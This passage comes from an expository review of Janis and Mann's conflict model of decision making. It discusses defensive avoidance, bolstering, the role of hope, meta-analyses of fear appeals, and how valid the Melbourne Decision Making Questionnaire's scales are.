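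In their view, one kind of conflict can follow the other within the same decision. The man may be torn on Wednesday because he dreads both the operation and the burst artery, and uneasy on Saturday because he has turned down treatment he partly wanted. His bolstering on Wednesday may even reduce his unease on Saturday. On this account, dissonance theory and the conflict model describe different stages of his week, and we don't have to choose between them on the evidence.

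Whether bolstering is a mistake depends partly on when it happens. Buttlar and colleagues describe Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones's version of dissonance theory, in which changing one's attitudes after a commitment helps one to carry it out. In the Harmon-Joneses' 2002 experiment, people who had first thought through the steps needed to complete a project changed their attitudes more after a close choice than people in a neutral frame of mind. If the man has chosen the operation carefully, he may do better not to reread the list of complications on the way to the theatre. The same selective attention does more harm a week earlier, when he could still change his mind.

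#### What draft resisters wanted to read

Janis and Rausch examined the period after commitment in a field study published in 1970. During the Vietnam War, some American students signed a pledge to refuse to be drafted, which could lead to prosecution. They compared men who had signed or favoured the pledge with men who had decided against it, asking how interested each group was in reading articles for and against the pledge.

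The study tested the selective exposure hypothesis that people seek out messages that support their views and avoid those that challenge them. Dissonance theory similarly predicts that the signers, having just made a commitment involving sacrifice, would be particularly unwilling to read attacks on the pledge. Instead, the men who favoured the pledge, including those who had signed it, were more interested in the articles against it than its opponents were.

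Janis and Mann took this as evidence that people's willingness to face a challenge depends on their coping pattern. A vigilant signer wants to know the risks of what he has done so that he can prepare for them, while someone in defensive avoidance would rather not hear about them. The result counts against the idea that people always avoid unwelcome arguments after committing themselves.

It is weaker evidence for the coping-pattern explanation. The men chose their own sides, so those who signed may already have been more interested in politics or more used to arguing about it. They may have already known the case for the pledge well and found the opposing articles more novel, or wanted to read them to refute them. A signer who reads an attack to refute it is not avoiding it, but he isn't necessarily open to it either. Expressing interest in an article is also easier than reading it and accepting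 what it says.

### Telling avoidance from good sense

Putting off a decision, handing it to someone else and sticking with the present option are often sensible. The concept of defensive avoidance is useful only if an observer can distinguish these cases from the defensive ones. The outcome is a poor guide, because a person may delay for bad reasons and be lucky. The following signs are better:

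| What the person does | When it is sensible | When it is defensive | What to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | Useful information is about to arrive | Thinking about the choice is unbearable | Whether the delay has an end point |
| Lets someone else decide | The other person is more competent | The aim is to be rid of the decision | Whether the person still faces the facts and helps with the decision |
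| Keeps to the present option | A real search found nothing better | The person has talked up its merits | Whether new evidence is admitted |

A further sign applies in all three cases, namely whether the person shuns reminders of the threat.

#### Waiting

Some definitions of procrastination assume that it is harmful. McGarity-Palmer, Excell and Ferrari define indecision, another name for decisional procrastination, as the "maladaptive postponing of decision-making" when people face conflicts or choices. *Decisional Procrastination in Academic Settings* notes that some researchers also use "procrastination" for strategic delay, but argues that the term should imply an unnecessary delay with bad consequences. These definitions exclude sensible waiting, but they don't help an observer classify a delay before its consequences are known.

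*A vignette study of option refusal and decision deferral as two forms* uses motive to separate people who intend to avoid a choice from those who are still seeking a good one. The second group includes people who deliberately defer a decision to look for more options or information. The article also places procrastination there, describing it as a delay that results from difficulty in committing oneself. This conflicts with Janis and Mann's account, in which the procrastinator has given up the search. Both kinds of procrastinator surely exist. A student who visits a sixth university because she can't choose between the first five, for example, is indecisive but still searching.

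People often seek information while they are undecided. Buttlar and colleagues cite research by Sawicki and colleagues in 2013, who found that people with more mixed feelings about an issue wanted more information about it. The effect was strongest among people who knew little, apparently because they expected the information to help. Conflict can therefore lead people to seek information as well as to avoid it.

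Suppose the man with the aneurysm tells the hospital that he will answer after a heart scan on Tuesday. The delay is sensible if the scan could change his choice and he intends to decide once he has the result. It begins to look defensive if he misses the appointment, or if he has the scan and then finds another reason to wait. Repeated postponement suggests that he has no real deadline, but a single extension proves little, since the scan might have raised a question nobody had foreseen.

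#### Delegating

A patient has good reasons to rely on a surgeon, who knows far more about arteries. Such delegation can be part of a vigilant decision, as long as the patient chooses the surgeon for her competence and tells her what matters to him. She can estimate the risk of dying in the operation, but she doesn't know that he would accept a high risk to avoid being bedridden unless he says so.

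Someone who is passing the buck has less interest in the options or in how well his delegate can judge them. He may leave the room when the surgeon explains the options, or ask his daughter to decide without showing her the letter. He may also choose a delegate who is easily available, or one who will reliably recommend what he already prefers. The delegate's competence is not enough to rule out buck-passing, because a frightened man can happen to hand his decision to an excellent surgeon. He is passing the buck if he would have handed it to almost anyone who agreed to take it.

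Some cases are intermediate. A man may trust the surgeon's judgement and also be relieved that he no longer has to think about it. Relief alone is not a sign of defensive avoidance, but it would become one if he refused to listen when the surgeon telephoned to say that his test results had changed.

#### Keeping to the present option

Bolstering is especially hard to detect from what people say about their options. Someone who searched carefully and found the present option best will rate it highly, and so will someone who has exaggerated its merits. Tait faced this problem in her survey of company executives. She could check whether their ratings of two locations agreed with the decision to build in one of them, but they would agree just as well if an executive had adjusted the ratings to fit the decision.

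Tait therefore compared the ratings with published information on 14 features of Michigan and the state each executive was comparing it with, at the time of the decision. A vigilant executive's ratings should follow the published figures more closely than a bolstering executive's. Tait called this a weak measure because a company might have had better information than the published averages, such as its own survey of local wages, so a better-informed executive could also disagree with the published figures.

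Watching how people respond to new evidence avoids some of this difficulty. If a third surgeon offers a safer repair, a man who turned down surgery after a real search should want to hear about it, whereas a man who is bolstering will tend to find fault with the surgeon or change the subject. But people who have searched carefully can also reasonably dismiss weak evidence, and may do so quickly because they have heard it before. A fair test would compare how a person responds to good and bad news from a source he already trusts. If he accepts an encouraging scan at once but demands that the hospital repeat a discouraging one, he is probably protecting his choice.

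#### Shunning reminders

An experiment described by Roth and Cohen shows why this sign must also be interpreted with care. In 1972, Averill and Rosenn had people wait for an electric shock while switching freely between two channels of a tape recorder, one with music and one that would give a warning signal before the shock. Some participants could prevent the shock by pressing a button after the signal, but 23 percent of them consistently ignored the warning channel and listened to music. Among those who could not prevent the shock, about half chose to listen for the signal.

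For participants with a button, listening to the music meant missing a chance to escape the shock. Those without one lost only the knowledge of when the shock would come, so the music was arguably the more sensible choice for them. Avoiding reminders is therefore a sign of poor decision making only if the reminders carry information the person could use. Even some participants with a button may have decided that a brief shock was less unpleasant than waiting tensely for a signal. To judge that decision, an observer would need to know how bad they expected the shock to be.

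The man with the aneurysm likewise gains nothing by reading about burst arteries every evening once he has finished his search, made his choice and arranged his check-ups. But if he is still deciding, refusing to open a letter from the hospital could deprive him of information he needs.

### How defensive avoidance differs from denial

In ordinary usage, a person in denial rejects the fact of the threat, as the man would if he insisted that he had no aneurysm and that the hospital had mixed up the scans. Someone in defensive avoidance may fully accept the diagnosis. He may say that both the aneurysm and the operation could kill him, and that he would rather talk about something else. Bolstering can come close to denial when it minimises a danger, but people can also bolster by exaggerating an option's benefits without disputing its risks.

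The distinction affects what might help. A second scan could persuade a man who thinks the first one belonged to someone else, but the avoider already believes the result and might just put the second letter away too.

Psychologists have also used "denial" more broadly, which makes it harder to separate from defensive avoidance. Roth and Cohen compare Janis's description of avoidance with Mardi Horowitz's description of denial. In their summary, Janis's avoidance includes procrastination, giving up personal responsibility, searching too little, restricting thought about the danger and failing to plan. Horowitz's denial includes numbness, keeping the traumatic event out of consciousness and memory, and avoiding reminders of it. Both include avoiding reminders, but Horowitz was mainly concerned with how people recover from trauma, while Janis and Mann were concerned with people who still had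 a choice to make, so their list includes faults in decision making.

Horowitz held that people in denial may miss opportunities to escape, and that the memory they are keeping out returns as nightmares, waves of feeling or sudden thoughts. On his account, they swing between shutting the subject out and being overwhelmed by it until the swings weaken. If decisions work in the same way, the man may avoid the subject all day and lie awake with it at night, and an afternoon visitor would overestimate how completely he has put it out of his mind. In their studies of women having abortions and of patients with cancer, Roth and Cohen found that nearly everyone used both approach and avoidance strategies.

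Avoidance can also help for a while. Roth and Cohen report that Mullen and Suls, in a 1982 review, found that turning away from a source of stress worked better when researchers measured the results immediately or soon afterwards, while attending to it worked better in the long term. None of the studies followed the same people over both periods, and the review covered only physical adaptation. Still, the pattern suggests that the man may lose little by putting the letter away on the evening it arrives, when he is too shocked to think clearly. The harm depends on whether he takes it out again while the surgeons can still operate.

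## Loss of hope as the condition for avoidance

Janis and Mann's model predicts that the man with the aneurysm will reopen the surgeon's letter only if he thinks he might find a better option than the two he has. It also predicts that another patient with the same diagnosis and just as much fear, who suspects that a third treatment exists, will keep asking questions.

Janis (1986) stated the claim more cautiously in *Problems of International Crisis Management in the Nuclear Age*, calling lack of hope "one of the major determinants" of defensive avoidance. In the flow chart, it is the only path to defensive avoidance. He thought it common knowledge that people who feel hopeless about nuclear war will not want to think about it, discuss it or hear about it from others. He added that researchers who feel this way will not spend their time looking for ways to reduce the danger.

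### The argument in steps

The reasoning behind the claim runs as follows:

1. Every option the person can see carries a serious risk.
2. The person does not expect more searching or advice to turn up a better one.
3. Thinking about the threat is distressing.
4. Since there is nothing better to find, thinking about the threat brings no benefit to set against the distress.
5. The person therefore stops thinking about it and avoids reminders.

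People may see only bad options because nobody has told them about a good one. Lindell and Perry conclude from research on disasters that inadequate information causes inappropriate responses more often than defective thinking does. They note that emergency managers can send city and school buses for residents without transport. A family without a car that has not heard about the buses may think it can only stay or walk, and give up. This would count as defensive avoidance under the model, but the family lacks information that a telephone call could provide, if it still answers the telephone.

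Hope also comes in degrees. Suppose that looking further would cost the man an amount of distress *c*, and has a probability *p* of turning up an option that is better than his present ones by an amount *g*. Looking is worthwhile if

p × g > c.

The man's life is at stake, so *g* is very large, and even a small *p* would justify another consultation. This agrees with Janis and Mann's rule that "maybe" counts as "yes". It also implies that people should be slowest to give up when the most is at stake, but Janis and Mann expected to find avoidance in those situations. They could reply that higher stakes also make the search more distressing, and that the man feels the distress today while the benefit is distant and unlikely.

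Fear may also affect *p*. A man who can't face another appointment has a motive for believing that it would be useless. His avoidance would then be causing his hopelessness, rather than the reverse. A survey showing that hopeless people avoid a subject could not show which caused the other. A researcher would have to change people's hopes and see whether their avoidance changed.

#### If there really is no better option

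The weakest step is the claim that thinking about the threat is useless once no better option can be found. Suppose the man is right that no third treatment exists. The operation carries a 10 percent risk of death, and at its present size the aneurysm has a 3 percent chance of bursting each year. He might reasonably wait. If the aneurysm grows until the yearly risk is 20 percent, the operation may become the better choice, but he will learn this only if he goes for his scans.

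Avoidance can be a defect even when no better option exists, because the person still has to choose among the bad ones and decide when to act. It does no harm if the options are equally bad or no choice is left, provided nothing the person might learn would change that.

For the same reason, loss of hope does not have to lead to avoidance. Someone may accept that both options are dangerous, stop looking for a third and compare the two carefully. Doctors presumably often see patients who respond this way, but the flow chart does not include this response.

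In Averill and Rosenn's experiment with electric shocks, being able to prevent the shock seems to have made people more willing to listen for the warning, as the argument predicts. But many people who could not prevent the shock also listened.

People also have limited control over what reminds them of a danger. Lindell and Perry use the term "hazard intrusiveness" for how often everyday events, conversations and the news bring a hazard to mind. It correlates with taking precautions against earthquakes. Reminders may prompt people to act when precautions are available, or the precautions may themselves be reminders, as when people see the bolts that hold their bookcases to the wall and think about earthquakes.

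### False hope

In the model, hope is useful because it keeps people searching. But a hopeful person may search for too long. If the man keeps consulting surgeons because he believes one of them must offer a safer operation, the aneurysm may burst before he has accepted either of the real options. Lindell and Perry describe something similar in disasters, where ambiguous warnings can lead people to seek and process information repeatedly until it is too late to protect themselves. These people end up as exposed as those who avoided the subject.

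Hope can also make people complacent. Suppose the man tells himself that medicine is advancing quickly and that someone will have invented a safe repair by next year. He has no reason to look for a solution, since he expects one to arrive without his help. He would answer "yes" to the third question in the flow chart, whether it is realistic to hope for a better solution, and he thinks he has plenty of time. The chart therefore predicts vigilance, but he has put the letter in the drawer, just like the man without hope.

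This result need not follow if hope means the belief that one will find something better by searching or asking for advice. A researcher who only asked people how hopeful they felt could not tell this belief apart from the expectation of rescue, and the two should have opposite effects on how hard people search.

### Hope and efficacy

Most later research on frightening messages has studied efficacy instead of hope. Response efficacy is the belief that a protective action works, and self-efficacy is the belief that one can carry it out. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) gives examples of messages designed to raise each belief. One, for response efficacy, calls vaccination the most effective single measure against tetanus. Another, for self-efficacy, tells computer users they can easily reduce the risk of a cyber-attack by choosing secure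 passwords and remembering to log out.

Both beliefs concern an action the person already knows about, whereas hope of a better solution concerns an option they have yet to find. The man with the aneurysm believes that surgery would repair his artery, so response efficacy is high. He also believes he could go through with it, since he only has to sign the form and turn up, so self-efficacy is high. But he has no hope of a better solution, because the operation may kill him and he knows of nobody who can offer a safer one.

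A person can also have hope despite low self-efficacy. A smoker knows that quitting would protect her lungs, but she has failed six times and doubts that she can do it. Unlike the man, she still has hope, because she has an appointment at a clinic next week and thinks the staff may suggest something she has not tried.

### Fear appeals from Janis and Feshbach to Witte

A fear appeal is a message that frightens people to get them to protect themselves. In 1953, Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave high-school students lectures on dental hygiene in three versions, from mild to very frightening. The most frightening version changed the students' reported habits least.

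*Appeal to fear in health care* lists the emotional reactions that Janis and Feshbach identified. Some people stop paying attention and avoid thinking about the subject. Others become aggressive towards the communicator and reject the arguments. Janis and Feshbach used "defensive avoidance" for attempts to ward off the message by forgetting it, losing interest in it, or denying or minimising the threat.

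Hope played no part in this early account. In *Appealing to Fear*, Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015) call the theory that grew out of it the curvilinear model. In this model, people's response depends on how much fear they feel. More fear makes them readier to follow a recommendation up to a point, but beyond that point they disengage from the message or disparage it. In the 1977 model, a terrified person who has hope and enough time should go on listening, so evidence against the curvilinear model does not necessarily count against the claim about hope.

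Later theorists focused more on the remedy. In 1970, Howard Leventhal distinguished between controlling the danger and controlling the fear. A smoker can reduce the danger by quitting, or reduce her fear by not reading the warning on the packet.

Ronald Rogers's protection motivation theory, first published in 1975, divides the decision into an appraisal of the threat and an appraisal of how to cope with it. *When information security depends on font size* sets out the parts of each. People appraise the threat by weighing its severity, their vulnerability and their fear against the rewards of carrying on as before. They appraise how to cope by weighing whether the protective action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy) against its drawbacks. For the smoker, the reward of carrying on is the pleasure of the cigarettes, and the drawback of giving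 up is withdrawal. The theory can also treat the man's risk of dying in surgery as a drawback. It would then explain why he refuses the operation, but not why he won't open the letter.

Kim Witte's 1992 extended parallel process model deals with that second reaction. According to *Accepting Restrictions and Compliance With Recommended Preventive Behaviors for COVID-19*, the model differs from Rogers's theory by separating a protective motivation, which leads people to accept a frightening message, from a defensive one, which leads them to reject it. People who perceive a serious threat try to control the danger if they also perceive high efficacy, and try to control their fear if they perceive low efficacy. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* gives avoidance, minimisation and rejection of the message as examples of fear control, and these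 closely resemble Janis and Mann's defensive avoidance.

The two models nevertheless make different predictions about the man and the smoker. The man perceives a serious threat and high efficacy, so Witte's model predicts that he will deal with the danger, while Janis and Mann's model predicts avoidance. The smoker doubts that she can quit, so Witte's model predicts fear control, while Janis and Mann's model predicts that she will keep looking for a method at least until her appointment.

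Experiments on fear appeals rarely involve people who see no good option, because they mostly recommend something fairly safe, such as a vaccine or a toothbrush. Janis and Mann would expect someone who believes such a remedy works to adopt it with little decisional conflict, a pattern they call unconflicted change. The experiments are most relevant to the hope condition when participants doubt that the remedy works, because they may then feel that they have no good option.

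### What the meta-analyses found

Several meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, have examined whether fear appeals work. They express each result as *d*, the difference between two groups' average outcomes divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. A positive *d* means the more frightened group moved further towards the recommendation.

Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples with 27,372 participants. In *Threatening communication*, Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) required experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour, so they included only six studies. Bigsby and Albarracín later combined 158 comparisons that measured intentions and behaviour, but left out attitudes.

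| Meta-analysis | Comparison | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | Frightening message against a milder one or none | 0.29 |
| | The same, with an assurance about efficacy | 0.43 |
| | The same, without an assurance | 0.21 |
| | Very frightening message against a moderately frightening one | −0.05 |
| Peters and colleagues | More threat against less, when efficacy is high | 0.31 |
| | More efficacy against less, when threat is high | 0.71 |
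| Bigsby and Albarracín | Frightening message against a milder one or none | 0.31 |
| | The same, with information that the remedy works | 0.35 |
| | The same, with no information about whether it works | 0.18 |
| | The same, with information that casts doubt on it | 0.23 |

An effect of 0.29 is small. It puts the average person who received the frightening message ahead of about 61 percent of the comparison group. In the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015), Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, also calls the effect small, but adds that a fear appeal "more than doubles the probability of change". That seems too strong. By the conversion that she and Bigsby used in 2022, a *d* of 0.29 corresponds to odds about 70 percent higher, and the probability rises by less than the odds do.

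#### Does too much fear backfire?

On average, very frightening messages did about as well as moderately frightening ones. Tannenbaum and colleagues compared the two in 21 samples from experiments with at least three levels of fear, so "moderate" meant a level between two extremes. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.34 to 0.24. The average therefore does not support the curvilinear model, but results varied widely between experiments, from −2.58 to 1.06. Some of the negative results come from Janis's own studies. In his 1954 article with Feshbach, the effect of the frightening message was −0.14 for less anxious participants and −0.68 for more anxious ones.

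*How Scary Are Threat Appeals?* compared the fear produced by 80 experimental messages with the fear people reported in 19 studies of real events, such as wars and hurricanes, and found about the same intensity. This is evidence against the suspicion that experimenters do not frighten people enough to make them turn away. But the man with the aneurysm has to live with his fear for months, while a participant who has just read about tetanus can go home and arrange a vaccination.

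The curve may still exist within individuals. Most experiments compare a group that saw a frightening message with a group that saw a milder one. Bigsby and Albarracín cite newer research that instead relates changes in the same person's fear to changes in persuasion, and finds a curved relation. There are too few such studies for a meta-analysis.

#### Does efficacy make the difference?

The most important prediction for the hope condition is that frightened people reject a message when they see no effective response. Tannenbaum and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which fear appeals backfire unless they assure people that a response will work, from a weak version, in which appeals without that assurance are only less effective. The average effect was 0.43 with the assurance and 0.21 without it, which supports the weak version and counts against the strong one.

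However, leaving out an assurance does not make people hopeless, because they can rely on what they already believe. Most smokers, for example, know that giving up would help. The two averages also come largely from different experiments, which may have differed in other ways.

Messages that cast doubt on the remedy offer a better test. Bigsby and Albarracín give the example of an HIV warning that told readers they could become infected even while using a condom. Across 17 comparisons, messages that cast doubt on the remedy did not differ reliably in their effect from messages that did not address whether it works. In eight of these comparisons, the messages also cast doubt on the reader's ability to carry out the remedy, and even these did not backfire on average. Such experiments are rare, probably because researchers consider it unethical to persuade people that they cannot protect themselves.

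A few experiments did produce a reversal. In Smalec and Klingle's study of bulimia, one message described talking to someone about the problem as easy, and another described it as difficult. Tannenbaum and colleagues calculate an effect of 1.40 with the high-efficacy message and −0.60 with the low-efficacy one, but each figure comes from only 22 people. An experiment by Wurtele and Maddux, with 40 people in each comparison, found an effect of 1.42 without any efficacy message and 1.22 with messages about both kinds of efficacy. Results from groups this small can vary widely by chance.

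Peters and colleagues found that threat and efficacy each changed behaviour only when the other was high. Witte's model predicts this interaction, but the finding rests on six studies. An earlier meta-analysis by de Hoog, Stroebe and de Wit estimated several interactions between threat and response efficacy at 0.09 to 0.14, none statistically significant.

Bigsby and Albarracín also looked separately at 19 comparisons, with 2,166 participants, in which everyone received a frightening message but the efficacy information varied. This information had an effect of 0.79, much larger than the usual effect of fear itself. The result shows that efficacy matters to frightened people, but not whether it matters more to them than to calm people, because the analysis left calm people out.

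Response efficacy appears to account for most of the effect of efficacy information. Messages about both response efficacy and self-efficacy did no better than messages about response efficacy alone. However, only one of the 84 manuscripts that Bigsby and Albarracín used varied self-efficacy separately. Lindell and Perry report a similar pattern for natural hazards. People are more likely to adopt a precaution if they think it protects people and property, while its cost and the skill and effort it requires make little difference. They caution that most of these precautions were cheap and easy. The pattern mildly supports Janis and Mann, since doubting that a remedy works is closer to losing hope than doubting one's own ability is.

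#### Persuasion is a poor measure of avoidance

These studies mostly measured whether people accepted a recommendation. People may reject a recommendation because they avoided the subject or because they considered the evidence carefully and disagreed, and they may accept one without thinking. To test the hope condition, researchers would need to record whether people sought information, considered other options and remembered unwelcome facts.

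*Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally had favourable effects on information seeking and processing, attitudes and intentions. Frightened people thus generally engaged with the subject rather than avoiding it, as Janis and Mann would expect when a vaccine is available. The only study that measured behaviour found no difference in uptake of the tetanus vaccine.

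Most of the experiments also concern dangers that people can reduce by themselves. About 80 percent of the messages in Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis dealt with health. The effect was 0.55 for cancer and only 0.06 for environmental and social problems, which individuals can do little about. This fits the idea that people need to see a way to reduce the danger, but the effect was also only 0.10 for dental hygiene, which people can easily improve by themselves.

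### Raising hope about the nuclear arms race

A Yale dissertation, *Coping with serious threat*, tested the hope condition using nuclear war, a danger that no individual could remove. In the first session, participants answered questions about how they perceived the threat and how involved they were in confronting it. In the second, they watched a film that made the threat vivid. Half then received a message intended to give them hope that nuclear war could be averted, and the other half a control message. A final survey measured their support for various nuclear arms policies and their tendencies to avoid the threat and to take action against it.

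If Janis and Mann were right, the group given the hopeful message should have avoided the subject less. But the experiment found no evidence that the message made anyone more hopeful, so the two groups probably had much the same outlook when they took the final survey. The dissertation rightly treats the experiment as an inadequate test, because a difference in avoidance between the groups could not have been attributed to hope, and finding no difference would not have shown that hope is unimportant.

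The failure suggests that a single message may be too weak to change how people feel about a danger they have known about for years. It may be easier to change expectations about an unfamiliar problem, or to give people a real source of help.

Even with a successful message, the experiment might not have tested quite the right belief. In the conflict model, hope is the belief that searching will turn up a better option. Hope that nuclear war can be averted is about an outcome, and a person who has it because he trusts the superpowers to behave sensibly could stop worrying without considering any policy. A better experiment would give everyone the same danger and the same unattractive options, lead only some people to expect that they could find a better one, and record how much information each group sought. The experimenters would also have to check that they had not made the danger seem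 smaller.

The 1969 experiment on the noxious taste and the loud noise comes closest to this design. Students who expected more information bolstered less, which supports Janis and Mann, but they faced only brief discomfort, and waiting for information is not the same as hoping for a better option. Tait notes that the evidence in the 1977 book was mainly after-the-fact interpretations of decisions and quasi-experiments, which cannot easily establish whether hopelessness came before avoidance.

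There is fairly strong evidence that frightened people respond better when they believe in a remedy. This makes the hope condition plausible, especially where people see no other option. There is very little direct evidence for Janis and Mann's more specific claim that, when all the known options are dangerous, the prospect of finding another keeps people thinking.

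## Questionnaires that measure the coping patterns

Asking people how they usually make decisions is much easier than testing the hope condition in an experiment, where researchers have to frighten participants and control what they expect to find. Mann wrote the Flinders Decision Making Questionnaire for this purpose in 1982. In 1997, Mann, Burnett, Radford and Ford replaced it with the shorter Melbourne Decision Making Questionnaire, which now exists in more than a dozen languages.

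### What the questionnaires contain

In the Flinders questionnaire, people indicate how true each of 31 statements is of them. Six statements measure vigilance, and five each measure hypervigilance, defensive avoidance, procrastination, buck-passing and rationalization. Rationalization is the closest of these to bolstering. UBC Sauder's *Flinders Decision Making Questionnaire (DMQ)*, an entry in a Canadian business school's catalogue of tests, gives an example: "I only want to hear information about my preferred alternative."

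The Melbourne questionnaire has 22 statements on four scales. The examples below come from the Flinders entry and UBC Sauder's *Melbourne Decision Making Questionnaire*.

| Scale | Statements | Range of scores | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilance | 6 | 0–12 | "I like to consider all of the alternatives." |
| Hypervigilance | 5 | 0–10 | "I feel as if I'm under tremendous time pressure when making decisions." |
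| Buck-passing | 6 | 0–12 | "I prefer to leave decisions to others." |
| Procrastination | 5 | 0–10 | "I delay making decisions until it is too late." |

People get two points for each statement that is true of them, one if it is sometimes true and none if it is not. Researchers add up the points for each scale separately.

Neither questionnaire has a scale for unconflicted adherence or unconflicted change. *Validation and invariance across age and gender for the Melbourne Decision-Making Questionnaire* (Filipe, Alvarez and colleagues, 2020) reports that Mann's team thought buck-passing and procrastination could stand in for adherence, and rationalization for change. These are poor substitutes, since people who see no danger in carrying on as before have no difficult decision to put off or leave to someone else.

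### From six scales to four

Mann's team arrived at the four scales through factor analysis, a statistical method that groups together statements people tend to answer alike. Each group is supposed to reflect one underlying factor, such as a tendency to procrastinate. The team compared three models of the answers to the Flinders questionnaire:

- two factors, one for vigilance and one for everything else;
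- three factors, for vigilance, hypervigilance and all kinds of avoidance;
- six factors, one for each scale.

The three-factor model is closest to Janis and Mann's theory, which treats procrastination, buck-passing and bolstering as forms of defensive avoidance. But the six-factor model fitted best, partly because a model with more factors can match the answers more closely.

The team then shortened the six-factor version. They removed statements for which the model explained much less than a quarter of the variation in answers. Scores for defensive avoidance and buck-passing were so highly correlated that the team merged the two scales and called the result buck-passing. They also moved one avoidance statement to the hypervigilance scale because answers to it were more like answers to the statements on that scale. The shortened version had no rationalization scale.

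The merger makes the name "buck-passing" rather misleading, because the scale now includes "I avoid making decisions", which does not mention anyone else. Of the scale's six statements, this one was the most strongly related to the underlying factor among the Portuguese adults Filipe and colleagues surveyed.

Mann's team thought the revised questionnaire stayed close to the theory. They concluded that their findings validate defensive avoidance "as expressed in the form of procrastination and buck-passing" (reproduced in Psychology Roots' *Melbourne Decision Making Questionnaire*), which leaves out the third form.

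#### Why the loss of rationalization matters

Suppose the man with the aneurysm fills in the Melbourne questionnaire after turning down the operation and persuading himself that aneurysms hardly ever burst. He made the decision promptly and by himself, so he can truthfully deny procrastinating or passing the buck. Because he feels calm, he scores low on hypervigilance. If he believes he considered everything carefully, he will also score high on vigilance. A researcher would then mistake his bolstering for excellent decision making.

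The problem is worse when researchers study changes in avoidance. Janis and Mann predicted that people who can no longer delay a decision or hand it to someone else will bolster instead. If a hospital set a firm deadline, its patients' procrastination scores might fall, and the deadline would seem to have cured their avoidance even though they had only switched to bolstering, another form of it.

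The failure of the rationalization scale is weak evidence against bolstering. People have to notice their bias and admit it before they can agree that they want to hear only about their preferred option, and bolstering is probably most effective when they don't notice. Researchers can observe bolstering better by recording how people rate their options before a choice, as Mann, Janis and Chaplin did in 1969.

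### The statement about pessimism

One of the questionnaire's five hypervigilance statements describes people who "feel pessimistic about finding a good solution" whenever they face a difficult decision. In the flow chart, however, this kind of pessimism leads to defensive avoidance.

This is probably the statement that Mann's team moved, since none of the other hypervigilance statements is about hope. If so, they first placed it according to the theory, then moved it because of how people answered.

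The statement seems to belong to the hypervigilance scale, although the table published by Filipe and colleagues lists it under procrastination, which would suit the theory. The table's headings for the two scales appear to be swapped, because the average answers add up to the reported scale averages only if the headings change places. The scoring key in *The relationships between social media use, time management, and decision-making styles* also assigns the statement to hypervigilance.

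The mismatch could mean that the theory is wrong, and that people who lose hope tend to panic instead of avoiding the subject. One less drastic explanation is that a hypervigilant person may be pessimistic about finding a good solution in time, which the statement does not distinguish from believing that no such solution exists.

People who are often anxious may agree with any statement about finding decisions unpleasant. In *Prefrontal Oxygenation in a Subjective Decision on a Situational Danger Assessment Task*, Balada, Aymamí and colleagues (2025) measured neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions, in 207 volunteers. Neuroticism correlated 0.66 with hypervigilance, 0.55 with procrastination and 0.47 with buck-passing.

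A researcher could learn more by taking the statement out of the hypervigilance score. If pessimistic people procrastinated and passed the buck more than others who were equally hypervigilant on the remaining four statements, that would give the theory some support. Even then, the statement mentions "a good solution", while Janis and Mann meant one better than the options already known. The man with the aneurysm may doubt that he will find a good option but still hope for one less bad than the two he has.

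### How well the four scales hold up

Researchers usually report the reliability of such scales as Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer the statements on a scale. It depends on the number of statements, *k*, and the average correlation between them, *r*. In its standardised form,

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

A common standard for alpha, a measure of how consistently people answer the statements in a scale, is at least 0.7. Mann's team obtained values from 0.74 to 0.87. *Psychometric Validation of the Melbourne Decision Making Questionnaire* (Akter, Naher and Ahmed, 2024) reports a study in Bangladesh in which the average correlation between the six vigilance statements was 0.38, which gives an alpha of about 0.79. The study kept only four procrastination statements, and their average correlation of 0.28 gives an alpha of only about 0.61. Even a scale with a high alpha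 may measure something other than its name suggests.

Filipe and colleagues surveyed 523 Portuguese adults online in 2018 and found alphas from 0.75 to 0.86. The four-factor model fit better than a one-factor model, scoring 0.94 compared with 0.78 on an index where 1 is a perfect fit and they required at least 0.90.

However, the one-factor model was easy to beat, because vigilance had almost no correlation with the other scales (−0.09 to −0.12). A more serious rival would have had one factor for vigilance and another for everything else, which they did not test. The other three scales had correlations of 0.69 to 0.72 with each other, and measurement error makes such correlations look lower than they are. Dividing by the square root of the two alphas multiplied together corrects for this. For hypervigilance and procrastination, the result is

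0.72 / √(0.79 × 0.78) ≈ 0.92.

The Portuguese respondents who described themselves as panicky were thus largely the same ones who said they put decisions off. Filipe and colleagues suggest that people use the defective patterns together or one after another, depending on the circumstances. A single survey about people's usual behaviour cannot show whether they do, and a general tendency to find decisions distressing would produce the same correlations.

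Two studies from 2024 estimated the number of factors from the data and reached different results. Colledani, Robusto and Anselmi (2024), in *Assessing key soft skills in organizational contexts*, analysed the answers of 319 Italian workers and found only two factors, one for vigilance and one combining hypervigilance, buck-passing and procrastination. Aluja, Balada and colleagues (2024), in *Psychometric Study of Two Decision-Making Measures*, found all four factors among 1,562 Spanish adults aged 18 to 90. The fourth factor only just qualified, accounting for as much variation as 1.28 statements, compared with an average of 1.13 in randomly shuffled answers. The three defective scales also correlated less strongly with one another in the Spanish study, at 0.41 to 0.47.

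The Spanish result deserves more weight because its sample was much larger and the Italian study used four possible answers instead of three. In both studies, people's answers distinguish vigilance from the defective patterns. There is weaker evidence that they also distinguish panic from avoidance.

#### Translations that dropped statements

Attar and Ouadi (2023), in *Adaptation and Validation of the Melbourne Decision-Making Questionnaire*, found the usual four factors among young adults in Morocco. Other translations needed more changes. *Adaptation and validation of the Melbourne Decision Making Questionnaire to Brazilian Portuguese* reports removing four statements. *The commission of crime from the perspective of decision-making differences* describes a Chinese version with 19 statements and three scales, for vigilance, buck-passing and "hesitation". Its example of hesitation is being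 unable to think straight in a hurry, which belongs to hypervigilance in the original questionnaire.

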